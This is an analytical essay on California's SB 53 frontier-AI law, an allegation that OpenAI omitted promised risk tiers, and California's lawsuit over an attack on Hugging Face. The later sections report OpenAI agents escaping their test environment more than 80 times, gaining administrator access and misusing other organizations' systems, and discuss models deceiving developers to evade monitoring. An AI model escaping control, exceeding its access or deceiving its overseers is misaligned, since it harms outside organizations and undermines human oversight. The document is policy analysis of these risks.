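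The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" and have more duties, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out:

| Duty | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
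| Publish material changes to the framework and justify them | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must include risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
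| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, also about following their frameworks | At all times |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also provide an anonymous internal channel | At all times |

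Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The law therefore does little about a chatbot that flatters a suicidal teenager, even if its developer tested it badly.

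A framework must cover ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, and its handling of risks from internal use. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but doesn't require any particular threshold or safeguard.

For each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report, but it must be published by the time outsiders can first use the model. If the law had been in force in 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, both reports would have been late, and Google could not have excused the delay by calling its model "experimental".

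When a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to give advance notice. The law also does not require it to list every change, so it can justify a revision in general terms and leave readers to find any weakened commitments, as several companies have done.

Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

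The whistleblower rules cover employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. A large developer must give monthly updates to any employee who uses its anonymous channel, and must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The rules meet some of the requests in the June 2024 letter, but journalists and evaluators such as METR aren't among the listed recipients for protected reports.

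An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. A rule like this could help someone like Tomek Korbak, who believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns, if those concerns met the law's standard of danger.

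A large developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish or report what it must, or makes a forbidden statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and a far smaller share for OpenAI. An earlier version of the bill had set the maximum at $10 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists other concessions, such as dropping whistleblower protection for contractors and adding the good-faith exception. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI.

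### How a company's own promise becomes binding

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. SB 53 does not require such a test, but it does require the company to follow its own framework and to explain in its next model report how far outsiders were involved. If the company skips the test, the state can seek a penalty. If it also claims to have done the test, it may have committed a second violation.

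The company can still withdraw the promise by revising the framework and publishing its reasons, so the law mainly makes it harder to break a promise quietly. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have dropped its general pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, as long as it justified the change.

A more basic weakness, according to ARI, is that the state cannot systematically verify that a company is following its framework, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Outsiders are most likely to notice a violation when something is missing from a public document, which is the kind of violation The Midas Project alleged.

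### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes it, the company said it would assess every new model for four kinds of risk:

- cyber offense;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- harmful manipulation;
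- loss of control.

In each category it would assign the model a risk tier from one to three, and each tier would require particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53 at least three times. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that a company then has to follow them.

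OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on severe risks, and that the newer document explained how its existing practices matched regulators' requirements. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks.

This reply is reasonable for some of the risks. A reader learns more from being told that Astra is at the Critical level for cyberattacks than from a tier number. A court might accept that a test under one framework can satisfy a promise in the other, especially if OpenAI wrote the second document as a guide to the first.

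The reply is much weaker for loss of control, which The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. The framework does track AI self-improvement, but a model could be poor at AI research and still escape from its test environment. Loss of control is also one of the few dangers that SB 53 names in its definition of catastrophic risk. The Midas Project has a harder case to make on harmful manipulation, because the definition does not mention it. OpenAI could argue that this part of its framework exists for European law and that California cannot enforce it.

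OpenAI might also say that it assigned the tiers but did not publish them. That would not help much, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the results of assessments under its framework by the time it releases the model. On a plain reading, OpenAI either did not do what its framework promised or did not report the results, unless its older tests count as a substitute.

The potential fines are small. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each missing category separately. OpenAI could probably resolve most of the complaint with a one-page addendum to each card, but no such correction is publicly known. There is also no publicly known ruling on the allegation. Only Bonta, not The Midas Project, can take the matter to court under SB 53.

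### What the law missed

The most serious known incident of the year, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, did not have to be reported under SB 53. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in the law involve actual harm. In the first, someone accesses a model's weights without authorization, or changes or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The July attack caused no known injuries, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion in damage.

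Only the fourth kind comes close to fitting. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes behavior during an evaluation designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability, which isn't quite a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI, so lawyers could have argued about whether the exclusion applied. They would also have had to argue about whether the agents had deceived the company and how much the risk had increased. When a reporting rule needs this much interpretation, a company can easily read it in its own favor.

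In this case, a stricter rule might not have informed the public sooner. OpenAI announced the incident the day after it realized its agents were probably responsible, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows. A rule would matter more for incidents that companies have less reason to announce. Even then, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Lawmakers will get anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027.

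SB 53 has a larger gap for models that a company uses only internally. The law requires a public report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to outsiders for use. Access given mainly to help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A developer could therefore use a powerful model on its own systems for a year without publishing anything about it. This gap may include the unreleased models that worried the employees who spoke to Axios.

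The law partly covers such models. A company must say in its framework how it manages their risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must then do what it said. It must also send the state regular summaries, but these are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the underlying assessments public, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The state could publish redacted versions, much as it lets companies redact other documents. Competitors might learn something from them, though Anthropic already covers some internal models in its public Risk Reports.

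On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to a law it once opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, so Engadget may have meant SB 1047.

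OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security. Both proposals would extend the law to the period before release, when the July attack happened.

The request was for monitoring, however, and the public learns nothing from monitoring unless the company must also report what it finds. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident also closely matches the Hugging Face attack, so it might not cover an agent that used another organization's computers without taking anything confidential.

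OpenAI had its own reasons to want such a rule, since it was already promising to improve its monitoring and a law would make its competitors do the same. TheZvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes the company's earlier proposal for a federal framework that would override state laws on the same frontier risks. Under that proposal, a federal agency would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not block their release. OpenAI was asking California to improve a law that it hoped Congress would eventually replace. The two requests are compatible if the company wants the improved state law to serve as a model for the national one, which is roughly how it explained itself in August.

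In November, Ziosi was still urging California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

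Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments took place "under strict control and with constant oversight" while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Like the eight states that sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, California is treating safety assurances as consumer deception.

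The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing benefits society too little to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people who use the internet. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so if the state wins on it, a company could be liable for dangerous experiments even if it had never made a public promise about them.

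Bonta also blamed the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Jan Leike had said much the same in 2024 from his own experience of working there, but Bonta will need witnesses or internal records to prove it.

The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from a brief internet connection to something much worse. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that, according to Bonta's office, some agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own systems.

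Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI has told the state. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. His office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, so the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which dismisses OpenAI's responses as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

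Drew Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, objected that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem all the leading developers had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and to its stronger safeguards. The Associated Press reports that he also mentioned a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoena.

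OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic has admitted that its models breached several organizations. But Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too. The argument could also hurt OpenAI in court, because if every major developer knew that agents might escape, OpenAI would have a harder time claiming that the attack was unforeseeable.

Bonta's allegation that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models during training and experiments is less damaging than it sounds. Evaluators often have to do this, because if a model refuses every dangerous request, they learn little about what it could do if someone got past its safeguards. Removing the safeguards makes the security of the test environment more important, though, so the stronger allegation is that OpenAI knew the environment was inadequate.

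OpenAI has acknowledged and described the attack, but no court has decided whether the company knew of the danger beforehand, deceived the public or created a nuisance. The pauses and repairs it announced after July are evidence of how it responded, but not of what its managers knew in June. Messages written in the weeks before the attack would be much better evidence for either side.

### Why Bonta used older laws

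The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But officials had already said SB 53 did not cover the attack, so it would have been a weak basis for the lawsuit.

The older laws also let a court do more than SB 53, which provides only a fine when a developer breaks its framework. Bonta can use them to ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, return money or property, and give up profits from unlawful conduct. He is seeking civil penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would together pay $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court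 counted violations differently, but its orders are still likely to matter more to OpenAI.

Bonta could have used SB 53's ban on false safety statements, which carries a far larger maximum fine. But he would have had to show that each statement concerned catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, or OpenAI's compliance with its framework. OpenAI could also have argued that it spoke in good faith. A general assurance that experiments were under control is easier to challenge as ordinary deception.

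Other states can do the same without passing an AI law. After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI and said the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California also had financial reasons to avoid a fight with its AI industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But an elected attorney general may also gain from suing an unpopular company, and neither incentive shows how strong his case is.

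### Audits and federal oversight

Lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong. Regular outside audits could find a broken promise earlier, and Illinois has added them to its law, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them.

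An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have asked in June whether the company had assigned its risk tiers, and in which document. More usefully, an auditor could check promises that can't be verified from public information, such as how closely a company watches its internal models. A legal duty to cooperate might also protect staff who share information with evaluators. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers say that sharing such information got them into trouble.

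A company that has promised very little can easily pass an audit against its own framework. The auditor may also be lenient with a client that pays its fees and can hire someone else next year. Auditors would need the power to choose what they examine and to publish their main findings, with only genuine secrets removed.

Few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and those who do often move between the companies and their critics. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

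The federal government has used less formal methods. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". It includes some of the same measures as an audit law, but no court can enforce it directly. A company that hires a friendly auditor, or none, therefore faces the same consequences as one that broke the 2023 White House commitments.

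The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has more power. The day after the signing, an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand internal records and could compare them with the companies' public statements. An investigation does not establish that a company broke the law, and the agency may close one without explaining what it learned.

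The accord and the inquiry could reinforce each other. If a company announces that an independent auditor has approved its controls, it has made a factual claim that the FTC or a state can test. So a voluntary promise could have legal consequences even though the accord itself has none.

### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

Critics can argue that laws like these punish the wrong companies. OpenAI created the risk tiers itself and now faces an accusation for not reporting them. A competitor with a vaguer framework would have had nothing to leave out. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise every developer to promise only that it will "consider" testing for loss of control.

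AI companies have responded to legal risk before by disclosing less. After authors used published lists of training data to sue OpenAI and Meta, developers had another reason to keep such lists secret. Companies have also replaced exact numbers in their frameworks with general language, but some did so before SB 53, so liability is not the only explanation.

The 80 incidents are perhaps the strongest evidence for the objection. OpenAI reported them to Bonta's office, and he used the number when he announced the lawsuit. Another company's lawyers could conclude that it should count its incidents less carefully, or describe fewer of them as a loss of control.

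Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes no framework, or releases a new model without publishing risk results, faces the same maximum penalty as one that breaks a promise. The good-faith exception covers honest mistakes, such as a careful test that failed to detect a dangerous ability. The law could still encourage companies to publish less detail, because it sets few minimum standards for what they must say. OpenAI's summary of its training data, for which the required content was also loosely defined, was only 250 words long.

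OpenAI has not stopped publishing since the lawsuit. Six days after Bonta filed it, the company released perplexity measurements it had previously kept secret. Those numbers probably posed little legal risk, so their release is better evidence of OpenAI's attitude to competitors than to prosecutors. The next revision of its Frontier Governance Framework will be a better test. If OpenAI deletes the risk tiers instead of reporting them, critics will have a good example of a company disclosing less after being sued.

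If a company does not know whether its test environment is secure, the public is better off hearing nothing than being assured that it is under strict control. The law should discourage such assurances without discouraging reports of failure. California could lower the threshold for reporting incidents, make it an offense to conceal one, and promise that a prompt and accurate report will not by itself lead to a penalty. Companies would then have less to fear from counting incidents carefully, and the state could still sue over the conduct that caused them.
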